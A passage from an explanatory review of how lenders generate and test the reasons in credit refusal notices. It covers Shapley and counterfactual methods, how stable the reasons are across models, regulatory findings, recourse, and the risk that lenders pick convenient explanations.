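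They also construct a third system in which $C$ gets a value of zero even though removing it alone reverses the decision. $C$ counts against the applicant in some combinations and in his favour in others, and the effects cancel. A lender can rule out that case by requiring each factor always to work in one direction, because effects with the same sign can't average to zero unless they are all zero. The first two systems already meet this requirement, so it would not help with them.

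They propose reporting each minimal set of features that would reverse the decision if set to specified values, such as their averages. To test this, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 23%. One refused applicant wanted $12,372 more than the average loan and earned $15,065 less than the average income. Shapley values computed for the decision using only these two features gave each a weight of 0.5, and changing either feature to its average was enough for approval. When the researchers lowered the cutoff by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but the weights were still 0.5 each.

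A logistic regression is as simple as credit models usually get, and its log-odds are a plain sum. But the difficulty here comes from the cutoff, so a simple model does not avoid it.

None of this makes a conventional notice unlawful, but a lender that tells applicants the top-ranked factors "caused" the refusal should first check whether those factors affect the decision as well as the score. For a list of four factors, testing every combination takes at most 15 extra runs of the model.

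### Do the reasons survive a change of model?

If a lender replaces its model with another that is just as accurate, an applicant with the same file may get different reasons. Blattner and Spiess give some evidence of how much the reasons differ by comparing the features that the same type of tool identified for the same person under different models.

The XGBoost model and the larger neural network are about equally accurate, but when signed SHAP tools named four features for each, an average of 1.2 (30%) were the same. Two different signed SHAP tools explaining the same complex model agreed on an average of 1.79 out of four, so changing the model altered the list more than changing the tool did. The overlap between the two models was 13% with unsigned SHAP and 11% with LIME.

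The two simple models use the same 44 features and are fairly close in accuracy, but their reasons overlapped by only 7% under signed SHAP. Two random lists of four features would be expected to overlap by 9%. The small neural network had little overlap with any other model under signed SHAP, so the low figure may be peculiar to that network. Still, it shows that using the same inputs does not guarantee similar reasons.

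These figures are for individual features, and grouping related ones would probably raise the overlap. The study also compared different types of model, rather than retraining one type on new data or from a new random start. Lenders who update a model every year would want to know whether retraining changes the reasons it gives. This would be easy to test by retraining the model several times, explaining the same refusals each time, and counting how often the first reason changes.

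Unstable reasons can still be accurate. Blattner and Spiess point out that two models can learn different patterns, and that a good tool should then report different reasons. A letter has to describe the model that made the decision. But an applicant who reads "too many inquiries" should not conclude that inquiries are his main weakness as a borrower, because an equally accurate model might have given another reason.

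There is also some direct evidence on the risk of explaining one model with another. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) compares reason codes taken from NeuroDecision, a commercial neural network, with codes from a logistic regression used as a stand-in. The two sets of codes showed different patterns, and the paper argues that the regression's codes do not comply with the regulations. The paper favors the product's own codes, so the finding needs independent confirmation, but it is consistent with the low overlaps in the Stanford study.

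Reasons can change even when the model stays the same. Sudjianto and Burakov got a different leading reason by changing the comparison group, as described earlier. Fernández-Loría and colleagues got a similar result with four LendingClub loans. When they compared each applicant with the average applicant, the loan amount was the most important feature in all four refusals. They then replaced the averages with values predicted from each applicant's other features, using a model fitted to approved applicants. Low income became the only explanation for three refusals and one of three explanations for the fourth.

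That reversal is less impressive than it seems. All the loans in the sample had the same interest rate and a three-year term, so the monthly payment practically determines the loan amount. The payment was one of the features used to predict the amount, and the prediction came within $123 of the actual figure for all four loans. So the amount would have looked normal for almost anyone, regardless of how much similar people borrowed.

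### What examiners found

In January 2025, the CFPB reported that some lenders were not carefully testing the reasons they gave for their models' decisions, which makes research on these tools more important. Its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes selected examinations of institutions that use credit scoring models, including models built with machine learning.

The findings on notices concern car lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand variables. According to a law firm's summary on LexBlog, examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied, for example in how they chose reasons when a refusal was based on the model's score. The examiners told the lenders to test and validate their methods for choosing reasons. The bureau did not say which method lenders should use.

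The findings show that the lenders had not done enough to make sure the reasons in their letters were right, but not that the reasons were wrong. They also don't show how common the problem is, because the examinations covered selected institutions.

Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but it is less certain that examiners still press them for tests. In January 2025, the lawyers expected the basic principles to outlast the change of administration. However, one of the circulars that the bureau withdrew later that year had reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of methods that approximate a complex model. The removal of the effects test in 2026 also weakens the part of the 2025 findings that urged lenders to look for less discriminatory models.

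Lenders can get some evidence from their suppliers. Zest AI, for instance, claims in *Model explainability reexplained* (2025) that its own experiment confirmed that its reasons were accurate. A lender would do better to run the two Stanford tests on its own model and refused applicants, with correlated features as the benchmark. It would also do better to report the results separately for people close to the cutoff.

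## What a short list of features leaves out for the person who receives it

A lender's reasons may pass every test described so far, naming features that the model used and that the refusal depended on, and still be of little use to the applicant. Barocas and colleagues argue that even an accurate list helps her only if four assumptions hold: that changing a feature corresponds to some clear action, that the lender can compare unlike features using only its training data, that the credit decision is separate from the rest of her life, and that the model is stable, that raising a given feature always pushes its decision the same way, and that it gives only yes-or-no decisions.

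### Features and actions

An applicant can change her credit file only by doing something in the world, and the same act may change other features too. Barocas and colleagues illustrate this with income and length of employment, and invented numbers make their example easier to follow. A lender adds $7,500 to an applicant's income for each year she has spent in her present job, and approves anyone whose total reaches $82,500. An applicant who earns $45,000 and has been in her job for four years has a total of $75,000.

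The lender could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with $7,500 more income. So she finds a job that pays $60,000, which raises her income by twice the amount she needed. Her length of employment goes back to zero, her total drops to $60,000, and the lender refuses her by a wider margin than before. If she had stayed in her old job and got a raise of only $3,750 after six months, she would have qualified.

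The explanation misled her by what it left out. Her four years in the job were helping her, so even a longer list of shortcomings wouldn't have included them, and she may not have known that they counted. The lender could also tell her what not to change, which is easy with two features but unwieldy with hundreds. It could mention only the features that the suggested change is likely to affect, but then it would have to know how people usually make that change.

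A loan applicant's best option also depends on how soon she needs the money. If a raise would take six months of exhausting work, and six more months in her job would be enough for approval anyway, she might as well wait. If she needs the money now, a new job is the better route, provided it pays enough to make up for the years of job tenure she would lose. Gaming comes from the same gap between features and actions, because an applicant can raise a feature in a way the lender didn't intend.

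### True reasons that lead nowhere

Some accurate reasons for a refusal give the applicant no way to change the decision. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, call these "reasons without recourse". They trained an XGBoost model on a public lending dataset and looked at one refused applicant. She could not change some of the four features with the largest SHAP scores, such as age, and no change to others, such as credit utilisation, would have got her approved. Two features outside those four, monthly income and having multiple credit lines, could each have reversed the decision.

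They propose ranking features by responsiveness instead. If $R_j(x)$ is the set of profiles that an applicant could reach by changing feature $j$, its responsiveness score is the share of those profiles that the model would approve:

$$\mu_j(x) = \frac{1}{|R_j(x)|}\sum_{x' \in R_j(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') = \text{approve}\}$$

In their example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve him with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always get him approved, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because he can't change it.

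The score treats every reachable value alike, although paying off one loan is easier than paying off three. It also considers one feature at a time, so every feature scores zero for an applicant who needs to change two at once, and for an applicant the model would refuse whatever she did. Cheon and colleagues suggest warning the first applicant that features can interact. For the second, they suggest that the lender could withhold the explanation and notify developers or regulators.

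A US lender can't withhold its reasons, and it seems wrong to keep them from the people who may have the most cause to complain. In another of their examples, a model refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. Telling a 62-year-old that she was refused because of her age is useless as advice, but she would need to know it to contest the decision.

An applicant may also fix the problem she was told about and still be refused for another reason. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for US public housing that has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A language model, given the rules and the application, correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused because of the home.

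The formal sufficient reasons described earlier show when this happens. Changing the listed features can reverse a refusal only if the list includes at least one feature from every minimal sufficient reason, because any reason the list misses entirely still guarantees a refusal. Listing a single reason is therefore enough only when it shares a feature with each of the others. Likewise, if a lender has several automatic grounds for refusal, an applicant who fails on five unrelated grounds can't learn how to qualify from a letter that gives four reasons.

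Arunkumar V checked seven sets of rules covering software permissions, food assistance, student aid and public housing. In six of them, no single reason was enough in at least 95% of the refusals that had two or more reasons. He counted every possible combination of facts equally, so these figures don't measure how often real applicants face several obstacles. He also had 20 language models explain such refusals. In 37% of the explanations that stated at least one reason completely, the person could not get approved by changing only the features cited. Asking for every applicable rule helped all the open models that had room to improve.

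### Comparing a year with a salary

A lender needs a common scale to say that one feature is a bigger shortcoming than another, or that one change is smaller than another. It usually bases that scale on the spread of values in its training data. Barocas and colleagues point out that a year in a job might therefore equal $5,000 of income on one lender's scale and $10,000 on another's.

The applicant with four years in her job could have qualified with either $7,500 more income or one more year in the job. The first lender's scale treats the extra income as equal to a year and a half of employment, so waiting a year is the smaller change, while the second lender's scale treats it as equal to nine months, so the extra income is the smaller change. The two lenders would therefore give her different advice even if they used the same model, and neither scale reflects how hard each change would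 be for her.

A more sensible scale would measure the money, effort or time a change takes. That suits advice, but principal reasons may need to name the features that are hard or impossible to change. If a decision depended largely on race, an explanation built around easy changes could lead the applicant to believe that she could have changed the outcome.

The same change can also be harder for one person than for another. Asking applicants which changes they would consider and which they would rule out should prevent some useless advice, though Barocas and colleagues doubt that people can list every constraint on their lives in advance.

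### The rest of the applicant's life

A lender may advise someone to stay longer in her job without knowing that she is about to leave it for better health insurance. Following the advice would improve her chance of a loan but leave her worse off. Raising her income may be harder than the change the lender suggests, but worth more to her because it would also help with other parts of her life.

Advice can also carry judgements about how to live. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, give the example of telling someone to reduce her debt by cutting non-essential spending. A lender might count church donations or family gatherings as non-essential when she would not.

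Several researchers have proposed offering the applicant a varied set of counterfactual explanations and letting her choose. This helps, because she knows things about her life that the lender doesn't. But the lender still decides which options she sees, and each option can leave out something she must not change.

### Models that change, reverse direction or set prices

Lenders retrain their models when the economy or their customers' behaviour changes, and explanations may change that behaviour. An applicant who spends a year following a lender's advice may then face a different model. Wachter and colleagues propose that the law treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that the lender must approve anyone who makes the recommended changes, even if it has since replaced the model.

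That would move the risk of a new model from the applicant to the lender, but it requires a precise target. A lender can keep a promise about $7,500 more income, but "income insufficient" gives it nothing specific to promise. Unlisted features also cause trouble. The woman who took the $60,000 job did what the explanation suggested, and could fairly say that the lender owed her the loan. The lender could reply that a counterfactual holds everything else constant, and that she had given up four years of employment. A workable promise would have to say which other changes cancel it, and she needed that warning before she took the job.

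Advice is also risky if a feature's effect on the model's output can reverse as its value changes. A model might favour people who have been in their jobs for two to four years over those who have stayed for five or more, so someone who waits too long could lose the benefit. The 24-year-old with three loans would qualify if he paid off one, but not if he paid off two. A notice that names a factor without its direction does little harm only if the better direction is obvious and never reverses. The direction constraints that the Wells Fargo researchers imposed on some of their features are a good remedy, although the applicant still wouldn't know from them how much she has to change.

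Finally, lenders set interest rates as well as deciding whether to lend. Barocas and colleagues describe a careful borrower who will accept a loan only at a low rate. The lender tells her that she could qualify by earning more, even if she doesn't reduce her debt, but doesn't mention that this would get her only a high-interest loan. A low-interest loan might require quite different changes. The obvious remedy is for the lender to ask her what rate she wants before explaining anything.

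### Who decides what the applicant learns

Most of these replies require the lender either to know more about the applicant or to tell her more about the model. The lender would have to look into her family life to know that a new baby or a sick parent makes a job change unrealistic. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender has to intrude on her and make assumptions about her interests to give her more control. If lenders used social media for this, people might choose their friends with their credit in mind.

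Giving up private information doesn't always reduce someone's autonomy. Clients tell their lawyers a great deal and let them make important decisions, but lawyers, unlike lenders, have a legal duty to act in the client's interest. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar duty for companies that explain their decisions. Such a duty would prevent a lender, for instance, from basing its advice on the interest rate that would earn it the most.

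Without such a duty, partial disclosure gives the lender a new power, because the lender chooses which part of the model to reveal. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, see this as a reason to reject such explanations wherever the two sides have opposing interests. An engineer debugging her own model wants the most informative explanation she can get, but a bank that expects a customer to contest a refusal has an incentive to give the explanation that is hardest to contest.

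The bank can shape the explanation without lying, because it can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the reference data and, within limits, the exact shape of the model's boundary between approval and refusal. Bordt and colleagues show how much the choice of method can matter. They applied four methods to one prediction about one person, and SHAP gave a large share of the importance to the first of the 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most to the ninth. They argue that nobody can settle such a disagreement by finding the true reason, because a complicated model generally has no unique one. The bank's concern for its reputation also gives the applicant little protection if they deal with the bank only once.

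Explanations can also be manipulated to hide the feature that mattered most to a classification, as Slack and colleagues did with LIME and SHAP in experiments that Sullivan (2024) cites in *SIDEs*.

These results show what lenders could do, but not that they do it. Regulation B also limits which reasons US lenders can give, although it lets them decide how to rank the factors. The conclusion that such explanations are pointless or even harmful when interests conflict seems too strong for credit notices. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner would usually do better to test a model's decisions directly than to test its explanations. That is convincing for discrimination, which often appears as a pattern across many decisions. But testing decisions doesn't help someone whose letter gives "recent bankruptcy" as a reason when she knows she never had one.

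Barocas and colleagues would at least require lenders to disclose how they generate their explanations. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh go further and compare the selection of convenient counterfactuals to p-hacking, which is trying different analyses of a dataset until one gives a publishable result. A single decision can have thousands of counterfactuals, so a company can search for one that makes its model look fair. Tailoring explanations to each applicant's preferences gives the company a respectable reason to keep searching.

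Their remedy is to register the method and its assumptions in advance and then stick to them. This would stop a lender from picking a different method for each awkward case. A lender could still choose a convenient method at the start, but regulators could see that choice and object to it.

Telling applicants more would also leave the lender less room to be selective, but it would reveal more about how the model works. The woman with four years in her job needs only two alternative explanations, $7,500 more income or one more year, to see that the lender treats a year in the job as equal to $7,500 of income. If she knows that the model just adds the two features together, she can work out the pass mark from her own figures. Reconstructing a real model would take far more answers, but an interactive tool that lets people try out changes could supply them. Barocas and colleagues therefore expect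 firms that worry about trade secrets and gaming to restrict such tools, though some exist, such as Credit Karma's credit score simulator. A lender could limit the number of questions per person, but applicants could still pool their answers.

### Understanding before advice

Adverse action notices have several purposes, but much research on explanations focuses on helping people get a better result next time. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think this is a mistake and that a person should first learn why the model refused her.

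They imagine a 65-year-old whose loan application fails mainly because of her age. She could be told that she would have got the loan if she had been five to ten years younger, or that she would have got it with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. Both explanations are true, but only the second shows her what she could do, and it leaves out her age, the main reason for the refusal.

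They compare this to a fire that spreads quickly through a block of flats because the building materials broke safety rules. If the landlord explained the fire only by what the tenants could have changed, he might say it would not have spread if they had put fountains along their walls instead of furniture. Even if true, that would shift the blame from him to them. Advice to a refused applicant can do the same by implying that she needs to change, when the fault may lie in the model.

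The argument for putting advice first is that people need to plan, and knowing how to reverse a decision gives them some control over their future. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply that knowing which options are closed also helps people plan. Instead of spending years paying off debt, the 65-year-old might prefer to look for a lender that gives less weight to age.

A harder objection is that the explanation about debt is also true of the model, so it too gives her some understanding. They answer by distinguishing central from peripheral factors. The moon's gravity has a tiny effect on a falling apple, but someone who mentioned only the moon would not have explained why the apple fell. The argument then depends on having a sound way to identify a model's central factors. They leave that problem open, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that it has a unique answer for complicated models.

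In practice, they don't object to advice and ask only that it be labelled as a recommendation and that the applicant always get the main reasons too. This fits US law, which already requires reasons but not advice, and the Stanford finding that reasons and suggested paths to approval often named different features.

### When a simplification is legitimate

A list of four features simplifies a model that uses hundreds, but it may not misrepresent it. Sullivan defends simplification by comparing it to scientific models, which often contain deliberate falsehoods. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles don't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect the result, so ignoring them makes it easier to see what does. Other simplifications distort the result. A 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution treated emissions from roads as spreading only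 five kilometres, and emissions from farms as spreading much further. This saved computing time but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers had to abandon the simplification.

To tell the two kinds apart, Sullivan proposes a test with four stages. The researcher states what the explanation is for, justifies the type of simplification, sets a rule that it must pass, and checks that the people who receive it understand its purpose and limits. If the purpose is to understand a decision, one possible rule is that whatever the explanation leaves out must make no difference. Write $b$ for the model's decision, $X$ for all the features and $I$ for those that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The rule is then

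$$b(X \setminus Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for every } Y \subseteq I$$

This rule is stricter than the similar keep-only test because the decision must stay the same whichever unlisted features we remove. The four-reason letter to the earlier applicant with 100 small shortfalls fails this rule, so Sullivan's defence of simplification doesn't apply to it. She also finds a considerable risk of failure in LIME and SHAP. A weaker rule would require the decision to stay the same only with high probability, which might be enough for an engineer looking for faults but not for an applicant asking about her own case.

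A list can pass the strict rule and still be bad advice. Suppose the average applicant has been in her job for three years. If we replace the woman's four years with that average, the lender still refuses her, so a letter that mentions only income passes. Yet that letter led her to change jobs. Sullivan's first stage deals with this, because an explanation meant as advice has to meet a different standard. It may leave out the main reason for the decision if the applicant knows that it is only advice. But it must be right about how features affect each other in the world, for example that a new job resets length of employment. According to a survey she cites, most methods for generating such advice don't aim at a full causal model.

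The last stage may be the hardest for lenders. Unlike physicists, who know where the ideal gas law is inaccurate, few applicants know what a refusal letter leaves out. Sullivan considers combining several methods so that each corrects for the others' distortions, but warns that several explanations at once can confuse people.

### What recipients do with explanations

Barocas and colleagues called for research on what people do after receiving such explanations and which disclosures help them most. None of the studies described here follows real applicants after a refusal. The housing applicants who acted on a language model's explanation, for instance, were simulated.

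*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) comes a little closer by asking people which of two pieces of feedback would be more useful to invented loan customers. One customer, Cora, is 57, and the bank has refused her a loan of $14,318. Both pieces of feedback say that the bank would still have refused her if she had asked for only $1,397, and one adds that this is because of her age. Such feedback could save her from making a pointless change, which a list of principal reasons may not do. But the participants were judging feedback for an invented customer, not acting on a letter about their own loan.

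Barocas and colleagues suggest starting with records of people who were first refused and later approved, to see which changes worked. The study should also include people who made the same changes and were refused again, or those changes will look more reliable than they are. A lender could get stronger evidence by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive different versions of an accurate notice. It could then compare how many in each group corrected errors in their files, reapplied and got a loan.
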